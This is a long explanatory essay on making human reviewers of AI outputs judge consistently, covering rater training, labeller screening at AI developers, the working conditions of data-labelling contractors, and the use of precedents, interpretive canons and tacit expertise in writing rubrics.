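Training can also prepare beginners for work usually given to experts. In *Successful implementation of a rater training program for medical students*, students learned to rate teams in simulated pediatric emergencies with good reliability. But in an earlier project, trained students marked more leniently than experienced raters.

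Training has not always made reviewers more accurate. The review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes an experiment in which 21 physicians scored videos of 242 medical students. Some had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier, where they scored and discussed four recordings. They were stricter than the untrained physicians but no more accurate. In *Rater Training in Medical Education*, Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020) found only 14 prospective studies of training for doctors who evaluate trainees, and some of those also found no benefit. Experienced doctors may be harder to retrain than undergraduates because they already have their own standards.

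In another laboratory experiment, raters who used a scale with the frame of reference built in were about as accurate as raters who had taken the training, which complicates the case for training over documents. Both the scale and the training give raters a common picture of each level of performance, so a project that can't train its reviewers might get some of the benefit by putting good examples into its rubric.

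### Why agreement is a poor certificate

Frame-of-reference training combines explanation, practice and feedback, and most studies test all three together. *Rater training* (Hauenstein and McCusker, 2017) separated the parts and compared them with a control group. Repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain. The explanation made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

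Training can make reviewers agree more while making them less accurate, so it is risky to certify them by agreement alone. Suppose an answer deserves 3 out of 5, and three reviewers give it 2, 3 and 4. After a lecture on the rubric, all three give it 4. They now agree perfectly, but their average error has risen from two-thirds of a point to a whole point. A project that tracked only agreement would certify all three and conclude that the lecture had worked.

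Large essay exams use a better test, which measures how closely trainee raters match a committee's scores instead of how well they agree with each other. Trainees study the rubric and benchmark essays, discuss them with an expert, and practise on essays the committee has already scored. To qualify on a six-point scale, a rater may have to match the committee exactly on at least 25 of 50 essays and be off by more than one point on at most two. The test is only as good as the committee's scores.

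But practice with feedback, which seems to matter most, tends to stop once paid scoring begins. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, notes that working raters rarely get immediate feedback because it takes too much effort to produce, and proposes a way to partly automate it. AI projects that mix gold-labelled items into the ordinary workload could give similar feedback by showing reviewers the correct verdict and the reason soon after each mistake. If they use gold labels only to decide whom to dismiss, they lose most of the training value.

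### How early chatbot developers chose their labellers

The developers of the first widely used chatbots relied more on selecting reviewers than on training them this way. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compared applicants' rankings of answers, and their flags for sensitive content, with the researchers' own, looking for about 75% agreement on each. They also scored applicants' replies to sensitive prompts, aiming for 6 out of 7. The labellers they hired went through an onboarding process and later agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups did not necessarily judge the same outputs, so the screening may still have helped, but the screened labellers were not unusually consistent.

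Anthropic controlled its labellers less. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them for agreement. The researchers later found that their own choices matched the crowdworkers' about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

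DeepMind wrote down more of the standard for Sparrow, a research chatbot. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behaviour into 23 rules, including one against pretending to be human. Some raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, and raters then judged whether it had. With such a narrow question, raters have less room to apply their own ideas of harm, though they can still disagree about whether a sentence breaks a rule.

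Meta had the most elaborate screening of the four. For *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave candidates four tests covering grammar and reading as well as judgement. In one, candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers. In another, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. Even so, when three people compared each pair of outputs in the later evaluation of the model, their reliability was only 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses.

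An entrance test mainly selects people who already judge as the developer does. In a calibration session, a candidate who got eight of Meta's 31 questions wrong would have learned why and tried again on new ones. Screening is cheaper, and it may be enough for obvious cases. But it gives a developer no way to retrain the reviewers it has hired when the standard changes, as happened when OpenAI reversed its priorities between training and evaluation.

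### The trade in professional reviewers

Developers now also buy judgement from lawyers, doctors, bankers and screenwriters, usually through firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. At Mercor, an AI voice agent interviews each candidate for 20 minutes about their experience and skills, according to Contrary Research. Some candidates complete a written exercise with a rubric before the interview. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times.

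*The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, a former journalist, signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. She then joined a chat channel where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. For her second project, the firm scheduled an onboarding call for a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed.

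The work passes through several layers. Some people write rubrics and others grade them. A third group scores chatbot answers against the rubrics, and a fourth writes a "golden output", the answer that should earn full marks. Some clients want rubrics only for tasks that their model fails, so workers must first find a request the model can't handle. Reviewing the rubrics is sensible, but the people in one layer often know little about the next. Workers usually don't know who the client is or what the data is for, so they struggle to work out what the client would want when the instructions don't cover a case.

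Pay varies widely. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reported that in November 2025 Mercor advertised contract rates from $20 to $185 an hour, while Surge AI offered up to $1,000 for start-up chief executives and venture capitalists. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive discusses why the company pays poets $150 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also found rates of $150 and more, but described even the most elite workers as expendable. A journalist interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* earned more if she completed more tasks. Paying by the task gives reviewers a reason to hurry through difficult cases.

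Projects can end without warning. The former journalist's first project stopped two days after she joined. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor ended their project and invited them to an identical one at $16. The new project had no team leads, and the support and help channels were gone. Ruth Fowler, the screenwriter who wrote for Longreads, went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026.

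These conditions work against almost everything the training literature recommends. Practice takes time, but one retail expert's target fell from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half, and she began asking chatbots for help, which data companies forbid. Feedback has to come from someone who knows the standard, but a television producer told Dzieza that when experienced professionals asked for guidance, a manager sent a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the caption "Use your judgment". He pointed out that workers who judged wrongly could lose their jobs. Confidentiality agreements also stop workers from describing what they learned on one project to colleagues on the next.

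Mercor's spokesperson replied that projects can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. Some workers did well, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month. The interviews also don't measure the quality of the data, which may be better than the working conditions suggest. But with this much turnover, the rubric may be the only part of the standard that stays the same from month to month. A firm that wanted to rely on its reviewers' own understanding of the standard would have to keep them longer.

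### Learning the trainer's mistakes

Even if a firm keeps its reviewers and trains them well, they might learn to repeat the trainer's mistakes. Studies of rater training usually define accuracy as closeness to a target score. In the experiments that Gorman and colleagues pooled, the targets came from three trained graduate students with about three years' experience on average, who scored the videos independently and then agreed on a consensus. That is a reasonable procedure, but it means an undergraduate who disagreed with the consensus was wrong by definition. The stricter physicians in the workshop experiment may also have picked up their severity from a trainer.

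A shared mistake is worse than a private one when a project averages several verdicts, because private mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose untrained reviewers make random errors of about 1 point. Training halves the random error to 0.5, but the trainer marks half a point too high and everyone learns to do the same. The typical error of the average score is then √(random error² / number of reviewers + shared error²):

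| Reviewers per case | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

With these invented numbers, training helps a reviewer who decides alone, makes no difference to a panel of three, and harms a panel of nine. The table makes untrained reviewers look better than they would in practice, because they often share errors too. For instance, the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found among labellers was skewed in particular directions. Still, a lone overseer has more to gain from calibration than a large pool of labellers does.

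Models trained on reviewers' judgements can also learn their shared mistakes. *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, a study of automated essay scoring by Wind, Wolfe and colleagues, found that a scoring program may reproduce the rater effects in its training data. A reward model trained by uniformly severe labellers could likewise learn their severity, and the high agreement among them would make the problem harder to notice.

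Coyne's accounts of the labeller's role imply that conformity suits people who stand in for the designers but not people who are meant to reflect a divided public. When a question has a factual answer, training risks removing useful knowledge. The medical guidelines give the example of an assessor who is an expert in patient-centred interviewing and weights it heavily. That emphasis makes the assessor an outlier, but it may rest on good evidence that the other assessors lack.

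Trainers can reduce the risk if they use practice cases to revise the standard as well as to train reviewers. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, the experts who set the target scores also rewrote items that they could not score objectively. They then ran a three-hour workshop for six novice raters, whose reliability rose from 0.04 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A group whose scores split unexpectedly could likewise ask whether the target score is wrong, whereas the trainer in the session that Gorman and colleagues describe only explains why it is right.

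## The case for precedents and rules of interpretation

After calibration, the shared standard is still in the reviewers' heads, so a project loses it when they leave. A record of decided cases would outlast them. People who favour this approach borrow it from common-law systems, where legislators write a fairly short rule, a judge settles each hard case and gives reasons, and later judges follow that decision in similar cases. A later judge can decline to follow an earlier decision by showing that the new case differs in a way that matters. Lawyers also use rules of interpretation, called canons, to read unclear texts. One canon is that a specific provision prevails over a general one that conflicts with it.

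An AI project could work in a similar way. Suppose the guidelines forbid specific medical advice, and a chatbot tells a user that people usually take ibuprofen with food. Two reviewers disagree about whether this breaks the rule. A senior reviewer decides that it doesn't, because the advice is the same for everyone and the user could read it on the packet. The next reviewer, who has to judge an answer about antihistamines and driving, can work from that decision and the reason for it.

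### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard explanation of why rules need this help, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies it to AI. General words have a core of settled meaning and an edge where competent speakers disagree, a feature Hart called open texture. Telling a diabetic user to double tonight's insulin is clearly specific medical advice, while the ibuprofen answer is at the edge.

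Hart gave two reasons why rule-makers can't remove the unclear cases at the edge of a rule by drafting more carefully. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they would want in situations they never imagined. The second problem is worse for a review project, because rewording the medical rule won't help if nobody at the company has decided how to treat information from a packet. Hart thought a judge in such cases has to make "a fresh choice between open alternatives". He thought some of this freedom was useful because the judge, unlike the rule-maker, knows the facts of the case.

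Reviewers face the same choice when two clear principles conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer lists diabetes and a brain tumour among the possible causes, another advises seeing a doctor, and a third suggests relaxing and getting some sleep. Labellers who value accuracy, referral to experts and reassurance could rank these answers differently depending on which principle they put first. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes this point about labelling in general, since a labeller has to interpret the request, decide which principles apply and settle any conflict before choosing an answer.

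Buyl and colleagues also measured how often labellers went against a list of principles when the principles agreed with each other. This happened in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's dataset and 15% to 20% of cases in another. Some of those labellers may have been careless. But Anthropic had mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "harmless" meant, so they weren't trying to apply the list.

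However, Hart doubted that examples could replace rules. A father who takes off his hat in church may tell his son that this is the right way to behave, but the son can't tell which parts of the action to copy, such as whether he has to use the same hand. A record of verdicts without reasons leaves reviewers with the same problem, so the senior reviewer's reason about the packet is as important as the verdict.

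### When a detailed rule is worth the cost

The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles what is allowed before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves much of that decision to whoever judges the case. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply. A detailed rule is therefore more likely to be worth its cost when many similar cases will arise, because it is written once and makes each case less costly to decide.

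Suppose a company wants people to review medical answers. It could write a one-page standard for $500 and pay $6 per answer for a reviewer's time to think it through. Detailed rules would cost $20,500 to write but reduce the cost of each review to $2. The company could also write the same one-page standard and spend another $10,000 on deciding 200 hard cases and explaining each decision. Reviewers could then look up the nearest precedents and decide each new case for $3.

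| Answers to review | Standard alone | Standard with precedents | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $6,500 | $13,500 | $22,500 |
| 5,000 | $30,500 | $25,500 | $30,500 |
| 50,000 | $300,500 | $160,500 | $120,500 |

With these invented figures, precedents are cheapest when there are between about 3,300 and 10,000 answers to review. Including the cost of mistakes could change this result. If the detailed rules caused one extra mistake per 100 answers, and each mistake cost $500, those mistakes would add $5 to the average cost of a review, which is more than the $4 the rules save over the standard.

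The value of a rule depends on how many similar cases arise. A chatbot may answer a million questions, but a rule about ibuprofen helps with only a few of them. Kaplow also recognised that precedent blurs the distinction between rules and standards, because a binding decision under a standard works as a rule for the next case of the same kind. A project can therefore start with a standard and add detail only where cases arise.

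### Case repositories and binding precedents

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build the stock of cases in advance. They began with 33 legal questions, many from a Reddit forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game company who sold user data and asked which legal strategy to adopt. In six online workshops, twenty legal experts discussed which kinds of AI response would be appropriate, from refusing to answer to giving specific legal facts. They also named the details that affected their view, such as whether children played the game and what data the company collected.

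An AI model then wrote variations on each question, changing one of these details at a time. In one version the game's advertisers collected no data, in a second they collected it independently, and in a third they shared it with the company. Members of the public would rate each type of response for appropriateness and harm, and correct any variations that made no sense. If their ratings changed between the second and third versions, a later reviewer would know that sharing data with the company matters.

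Feng and colleagues describe a process but do not test whether it improves verdicts. They warn that ambiguous cases, and cases on which people take no firm view, may make poor precedents. This is sensible when a case is ambiguous because it lacks a key fact. But if the project also drops cases on which informed people are torn, reviewers will have few precedents for the cases where they most need them.

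Chen and Zhang (2023) tested precedents on human reviewers in *Case Law Grounding*. They recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments, and 60 online workers to rate the toxicity of social media posts. With the written guidelines, participants ticked the rules that applied and gave a verdict. With precedents, software found the 15 past cases with the most similar wording, and participants marked which were good precedents for the new case. The verdicts in those precedents then determined the result.

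Precedents improved accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points in four of the five groups. In the fifth, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, the gain was only 3.3 points and could have been chance. A language model that used the same method improved by 20.8 to 32.9 points in the same four groups.

After reading the past cases, participants also gave their own verdicts, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the four groups that had gained from precedents, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written guidelines. Reviewers seem to be good at recognising a relevant precedent but less good at following it, like the doctors in Dawes's account who noticed the right features in a biopsy but combined them badly. In the forum about disputes, though, participants' own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based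 on guidelines, so binding people to precedents is not always best.

Accuracy here meant agreement with each group's recorded verdicts, and the precedents came from the same records, so reviewers with precedents could see how that group had judged similar cases. That is a fair test if the aim is consistency with a community's practice, but it provides no evidence that the practice was right. A project that binds its reviewers to past decisions also makes them repeat any mistakes in those decisions. Buyl and colleagues point out that courts develop precedents slowly, with time for review and correction, whereas a trained model can repeat a labeller's choice across millions of conversations.

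Caputo raises a deeper difficulty, drawn from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, and a collection of cases does not establish which similarities matter. Chen and Zhang searched for candidate precedents with similar wording and left the reviewer to decide which similarities mattered. Feng and colleagues asked experts which ones mattered, but Caputo objects that this excludes similarities that matter to other people.

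Caputo would start with principles that members of the public choose. An AI model would write borderline cases for each principle, and people would decide the cases, with the option of explaining their decisions. People who started from different principles would sometimes reach the same verdict without agreeing on why, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. Such agreements would let a divided panel settle a case, but they bring back the problem of the hat, since a verdict without an agreed reason gives the next reviewer little help with a slightly different case. Caputo would therefore record modest, low-level principles alongside the cases. He wrote the first version in 2024, has since begun working with the case repository team, and says the combination still needs experiments.

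### Testing how readers interpret a rule

Courts can also reduce disagreement by clarifying the rule or by telling judges how to read it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on AI models. The study used 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and 5,000 real conversations from the WildChat collection. Five models from different families or generations judged whether the chatbot's response complied with a rule.

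The study measures disagreement as entropy. If *p* is the share of judges who say that a response complies and *q* is the share who say it doesn't, then:

entropy = −(*p* log₂ *p* + *q* log₂ *q*)

Unanimous verdicts have an entropy of 0, and an even split has an entropy of 1. With five judges, one dissenter gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. Two rules divided the panel more than 85% of the time. One required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination, which is hard to judge in a response about spreadsheet formulas. The original constitution was used to compare two responses and choose the one that better served a principle, but He and colleagues turned each comparison into a requirement for a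 single response. This change probably caused some of the disagreement, because a rule that helps in choosing between two responses can make little sense as a test of one.

For the five rules that divided the panel most, He and colleagues then told all the models to use the same interpretive strategy, drawn from 12 they had adapted from legal canons. For instance, the models could read a rule narrowly, keeping to the ordinary meaning of its words, or broadly, considering what its designer wanted to achieve. Another strategy was to treat anything the rule doesn't cover as outside its scope. The models disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they had no strategy.

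No strategy worked best for every rule. Most helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only one of the 12 resolved more disagreement than it created for a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit. Hart had expected canons to have such limits. He wrote that they can reduce uncertainty, but that they are themselves general rules in general words, so people have to interpret them too.

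In a separate experiment, He and colleagues had an AI model rewrite five rules. A single judge model applied each version 12 times, once with each strategy, and the rewriting model aimed for versions on which those 12 verdicts agreed. Disagreement on the 5,000 test conversations fell sharply for all five. Three of them show the kinds of change involved:

| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
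|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

### Consistent readings can be wrong

The first two rewrites, and a third on freedom of thought and expression, replaced a duty to do something with a ban on doing the opposite. For example, a response about spreadsheets does nothing to oppose torture, but it clearly complies with a ban on promoting it. The new rule is easier to apply partly because it requires less. Anthropic may have wanted this weaker requirement from the start, but the fall in entropy can't show whether it did.

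He and colleagues asked seven people whether the rewrites had substantially changed the rules' meaning. The versions in the table passed. They came from a model trained on all five rules and rewarded partly for staying close to the original wording. A simpler method, prompting a model to revise a rule repeatedly, failed. It turned the rule about long-term risks for humanity into a demand that every response include an original song or rhyme to promote positive behaviour. Reviewers would agree almost perfectly on whether a response met that demand, but they would fail nearly every good answer.

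To prevent such results, a judge may set aside a provision that leads to an outcome no reasonable person could endorse. For the same reason, He and colleagues want people to review rewritten rules. They acknowledge that more consistent judgements may still miss what the rule-maker intended.

The low entropy scores may also overstate how much different readers would agree. The rule about universal equality was among the most divisive for the five-model panel, yet among the least divisive when one model applied it with different strategies. That model evidently gave the same answer whichever strategy it used, while other models gave different ones. The rewriting experiment also used a single-model panel, so its near-zero scores don't show that five different models would agree on the new wording, let alone five people.

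### Revising instructions from contested cases

A better test would compare the verdicts that a set of instructions produces with the verdicts that the people who wrote them would give. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in a project on mathematics tutoring. Two experienced educators sorted tutors' remarks into 29 types of teaching move, plus a category for remarks that fitted none. They met weekly for six months to label remarks, argue about their disagreements and revise their codebook, a written guide to the categories.

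The researchers went back to the first version of the codebook and had six AI models apply it to 6,595 new remarks. They then used the remarks the models disagreed on to revise the codebook in three ways. In the first, an AI model drafted changes and the educators edited them. In the second, the model wrote questions about the boundaries between categories, such as what to do when a remark serves two purposes, and the educators answered them. In the third, the educators labelled the contested remarks in context and gave their reasons, and the model turned these decisions into revised instructions.

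The six AI models then used each codebook to label 4,032 remarks on which the educators had already agreed:

| Codebook | Match with the educators' labels | Time per educator for the revision |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | None |
| Revised by AI alone | 53.1% | None |
| Educators edited AI drafts (best version) | 53.7% | 53 minutes |
| Educators answered questions (best version) | 60.5% | 179 minutes |
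| Educators decided contested cases with reasons | 64.9% | 169 minutes |
| Educators' own final version | 57.8% | Developed over six months |

This supports the practice of deciding hard cases and giving reasons. The educators did better when they worked from particular remarks than when they answered questions asking them to state general boundaries. They also found it easier, rating the mental effort at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 7 for the questions. But the questions were still useful, and the educators rated them highest for raising distinctions they had not considered. Checking an AI's drafts achieved almost nothing, perhaps because the model had predicted which side of each boundary the educators would choose.

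This doesn't show that three hours can replace six months, because the educators made these decisions after finishing the original project and brought everything they had learned from it. They also used the three methods in the same order, and each method changed a different set of categories. The comparison may also be unfair to their final codebook. They didn't revisit labels once they had agreed on them, so if their understanding changed in May, the final codebook could be counted as wrong for disagreeing with a label from February.

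The readers were AI models, and He, Zhou and colleagues suggest that wording that suits a model may not suit a person. Even the best codebook failed to match more than a third of the educators' labels. A human grader might get more from reading the 120 contested decisions and their reasons than from the instructions a model derived from them, but the study didn't test this.

### Facebook's rulebook and its Oversight Board

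Content moderation, in which people decide which posts a platform should remove, has tried both detailed rules and published decisions on a huge scale. *The New Governors* (2018), by the legal scholar Kate Klonick, describes the first stage, based partly on interviews with people who had run these systems. Facebook's early moderators had about a page of instructions. They were to delete a few listed things and anything else that made them feel bad. This could work while the team was small and its members had similar backgrounds.

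Klonick gives three reasons why Facebook replaced this standard with detailed internal rules. The number of users and posts grew quickly, the users became more diverse, and the company came to rely on large teams of moderators from many backgrounds. Kaplow's analysis predicts the effect of volume. The other two reasons concern agreement, because a gut feeling is a usable standard only among people who react to content in similar ways.

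The rules still produced decisions that competent people rejected. Facebook's rules prohibited images of naked children, so in 2016 it removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Any moderator who applied the rule faithfully would have made the same mistake. Facebook restored the photograph after an international outcry.

Facebook later set up the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review a small selection of its moderation decisions and publish their reasons. In its first five decisions, in January 2021, the Board overturned Facebook four times. Under its charter, earlier decisions are highly persuasive when the facts and policies are similar. Facebook has to carry out the Board's decision on a post unless that would break the law, but it can decline the Board's wider recommendations.

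In one of those first cases, a user had posted a quotation and attributed it to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels. The user said the post criticized Donald Trump. Facebook told the Board that it treated quotations from such figures as support for them unless the user made another purpose clear. It had not published this rule of interpretation, so users had no way to follow it. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post and recommended that it explain, with examples, what counted as praise or support.

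The Board's decisions affect ordinary moderation mainly when Facebook turns them into new rules. The Board decides very few cases and moderators have little time to read long opinions, so it can't guide them the way an appeal court guides lower courts. An AI company with thousands of reviewers would probably need a similar arrangement, with a small group deciding hard cases and someone else turning the decisions into short instructions, though a panel of 20 specialists could use the decisions directly.

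### Rules and reasons in the AI companies' own documents

AI companies face a similar choice between rules and reasons when they write guidance for their models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was replacing a simple list of principles with a document meant to teach the model why it should act in certain ways. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) mostly favours cultivating good judgement over clear rules and decision procedures, though it keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. According to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues), the document is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude itself.

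OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented an earlier version as a complete account of the reasons for refusing a request. A complete list helps a grader check a refusal against the text, but if Hart was right, it will still be unclear whether the wording covers some requests.

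Both documents guide models, but someone still has to decide whether a model has followed them, which is harder when the guidance consists of reasons. A grader with little medical knowledge can check whether an answer contains a specific dose. If the guidance is to be frank about medicine while protecting people who may be at risk, the grader has to recognise signs of risk, know how dangerous the information is, and decide whether the answer struck a reasonable balance. Reasons help with unforeseen cases, but two careful graders can accept the same reason and disagree about what it requires.

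Graders would also need to know how to interpret the document. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the method of interpretation among the choices a developer has to make when aligning a system with legal rules, and the same choice arises here. A grader who keeps to the text might pass an answer that breaks no stated requirement, while one who considers the text's purpose might fail the same answer. A company could choose one approach and publish worked decisions alongside the principles, so that graders can see how much weight each reason carried.

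Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher who argued most influentially for interpreting law through its underlying principles, thought judges could spell out only so much of this reasoning. Caputo quotes him conceding that judges come to rely on their own working conception of the law, so that a decision becomes "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis".

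## The case that some judgement cannot be written down

Dworkin was describing judges, but several philosophers have argued that everyone who applies a standard eventually has to go by feel, and some education researchers have reached a similar view about marking. If they are right, a review project can improve its documents for years and still depend on whom it hires.

"Cannot be written down" can mean four things. An expert may know something that nobody has thought to ask about. People may be able to show a standard through examples without being able to describe it. A standard may have more exceptions than any document could list. Or people may disagree about the answer, so there is no settled answer to write down. Confusing these problems can waste a lot of money, for instance on long interviews with experts about a question they disagree on.

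### Why rules need people who can apply them

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a good chess player who teaches a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and doesn't know how to apply it. A further rule about when to use each maxim won't help, since he would need to know how to apply that one too. If people had to consult a rule before acting intelligently, and consulting it well also took intelligence, nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

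Rubric writers run into the same regress. Suppose a grader has to decide whether a legal memo "raises the strongest counter-argument". A note might define this as the counter-argument most likely to persuade a court. That helps a grader who knows what persuades courts, but one who doesn't will need another note.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a related argument about a pupil who learns to add 2. The pupil writes the series correctly up to 1000 and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he took "add 2" to mean what other people would mean by "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Everything he wrote in his lessons fits both that reading and the normal one. The teacher can offer an interpretation of the rule, but the pupil can misread that too. Wittgenstein concluded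 that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this ability comes from training and a shared custom of using the rule.

This argument applies to adding 2 as much as to grading memos, yet almost everyone who learns to add 2 writes 1002 after 1000. So it shows that every rubric depends on readers with similar training, which is a good reason to calibrate reviewers, but not that any particular judgement can't be written down. Ryle even granted that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed.

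Philosophers still dispute whether Ryle was right that knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that some of his later critics framed the dispute in terms that already assume he is wrong. A review project does not need to settle this, because even if the good player's skill consists of facts, reciting them to the poor player was not enough to pass it on.

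### Knowledge that experts leave out

In the 1970s and 1980s, developers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called this step the field's bottleneck, because specialists who handled cases well had trouble explaining how they did it. The work was slow but could succeed, as it did with MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed them. They found 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

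More recent studies have counted what experts leave out. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency procedure that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. They compared each lesson with a full list of steps they had compiled with the help of three other surgeons.

| Kind of step | Number on the full list | Average number omitted |
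|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The teachers explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. The usual explanation is that years of practice make the steps automatic, so experts no longer notice them.

Cognitive task analysis is an interview method that tries to recover these steps. The interviewer typically goes through the job in order and asks at each decision what the alternatives were and what would have changed the expert's mind. In the airway study, the three experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps without prompting and 31 with prompting. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure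 unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. One surgeon, chosen at random for a structured interview, gave a much more complete account, though with only one such interview it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the method. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, give the same figure of about 70% for complex tasks in general.

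These results suggest that experts who write rubrics from memory will leave out steps, but they don't support the claim that some judgement cannot be written down. The researchers could count an omission only because somebody eventually stated the missing step, so their list could not include knowledge that nobody can state.

An AI project can expect many gaps of this kind. Suppose a finance manager approves payments proposed by a software agent, and her guidelines cover amounts and signatures. Someone watching her work might notice that she also checks whether the supplier's bank details have changed recently, because fraudsters often change them. When asked, she can explain this check in a sentence, which gives the project a new decision rule. Studying several experts will usually reveal more of these habits than studying one.

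### Standards that people can show but not describe

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote about "things that we know but cannot tell". Most cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance, and some who explain it wrongly still ride well. People recognise a friend's face, although any description they gave would fit millions of others. British police used a file of 550 facial features to build likenesses of suspects from witnesses' memories, but Polanyi noted that a likeness could serve only as one clue among others. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but they have to see patients to learn what those symptoms look like.

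Polanyi's explanation is that someone who recognises a face relies on its details without attending to them. Attending to them one by one can make the whole harder to see, much as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. Teachers can point to examples, but pupils still have to work out what the examples have in common, which the teachers can't put into words.

He accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and he thought that breaking a whole into parts deepens understanding if people then put the parts back together. This suggests that reviewers should study the criteria and then judge the answer as a whole. The AI judge that Gunjal and colleagues tested also worked better this way.

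Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, went further in *Mind over Machine* (1986), where he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules and experts mostly don't. Experts see what a situation calls for because it resembles others they have dealt with, so when asked for their rules, they give the ones they learned as beginners. The brothers had an international chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud to him. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. One player's games are weak evidence, but they make it hard to believe that he was working through a list of rules.

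Chess masters find out quickly when a move was bad, but reviewers often never learn that a judgement was wrong. In the studies that Grove and colleagues collected, experienced clinicians were no more accurate than inexperienced ones. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded that people can trust it only in a regular environment where they have had the chance to learn from feedback. By that test, an overseer who hears about every payment that went wrong has more reason to trust their intuition than a labeller who never learns whether their labels were right.

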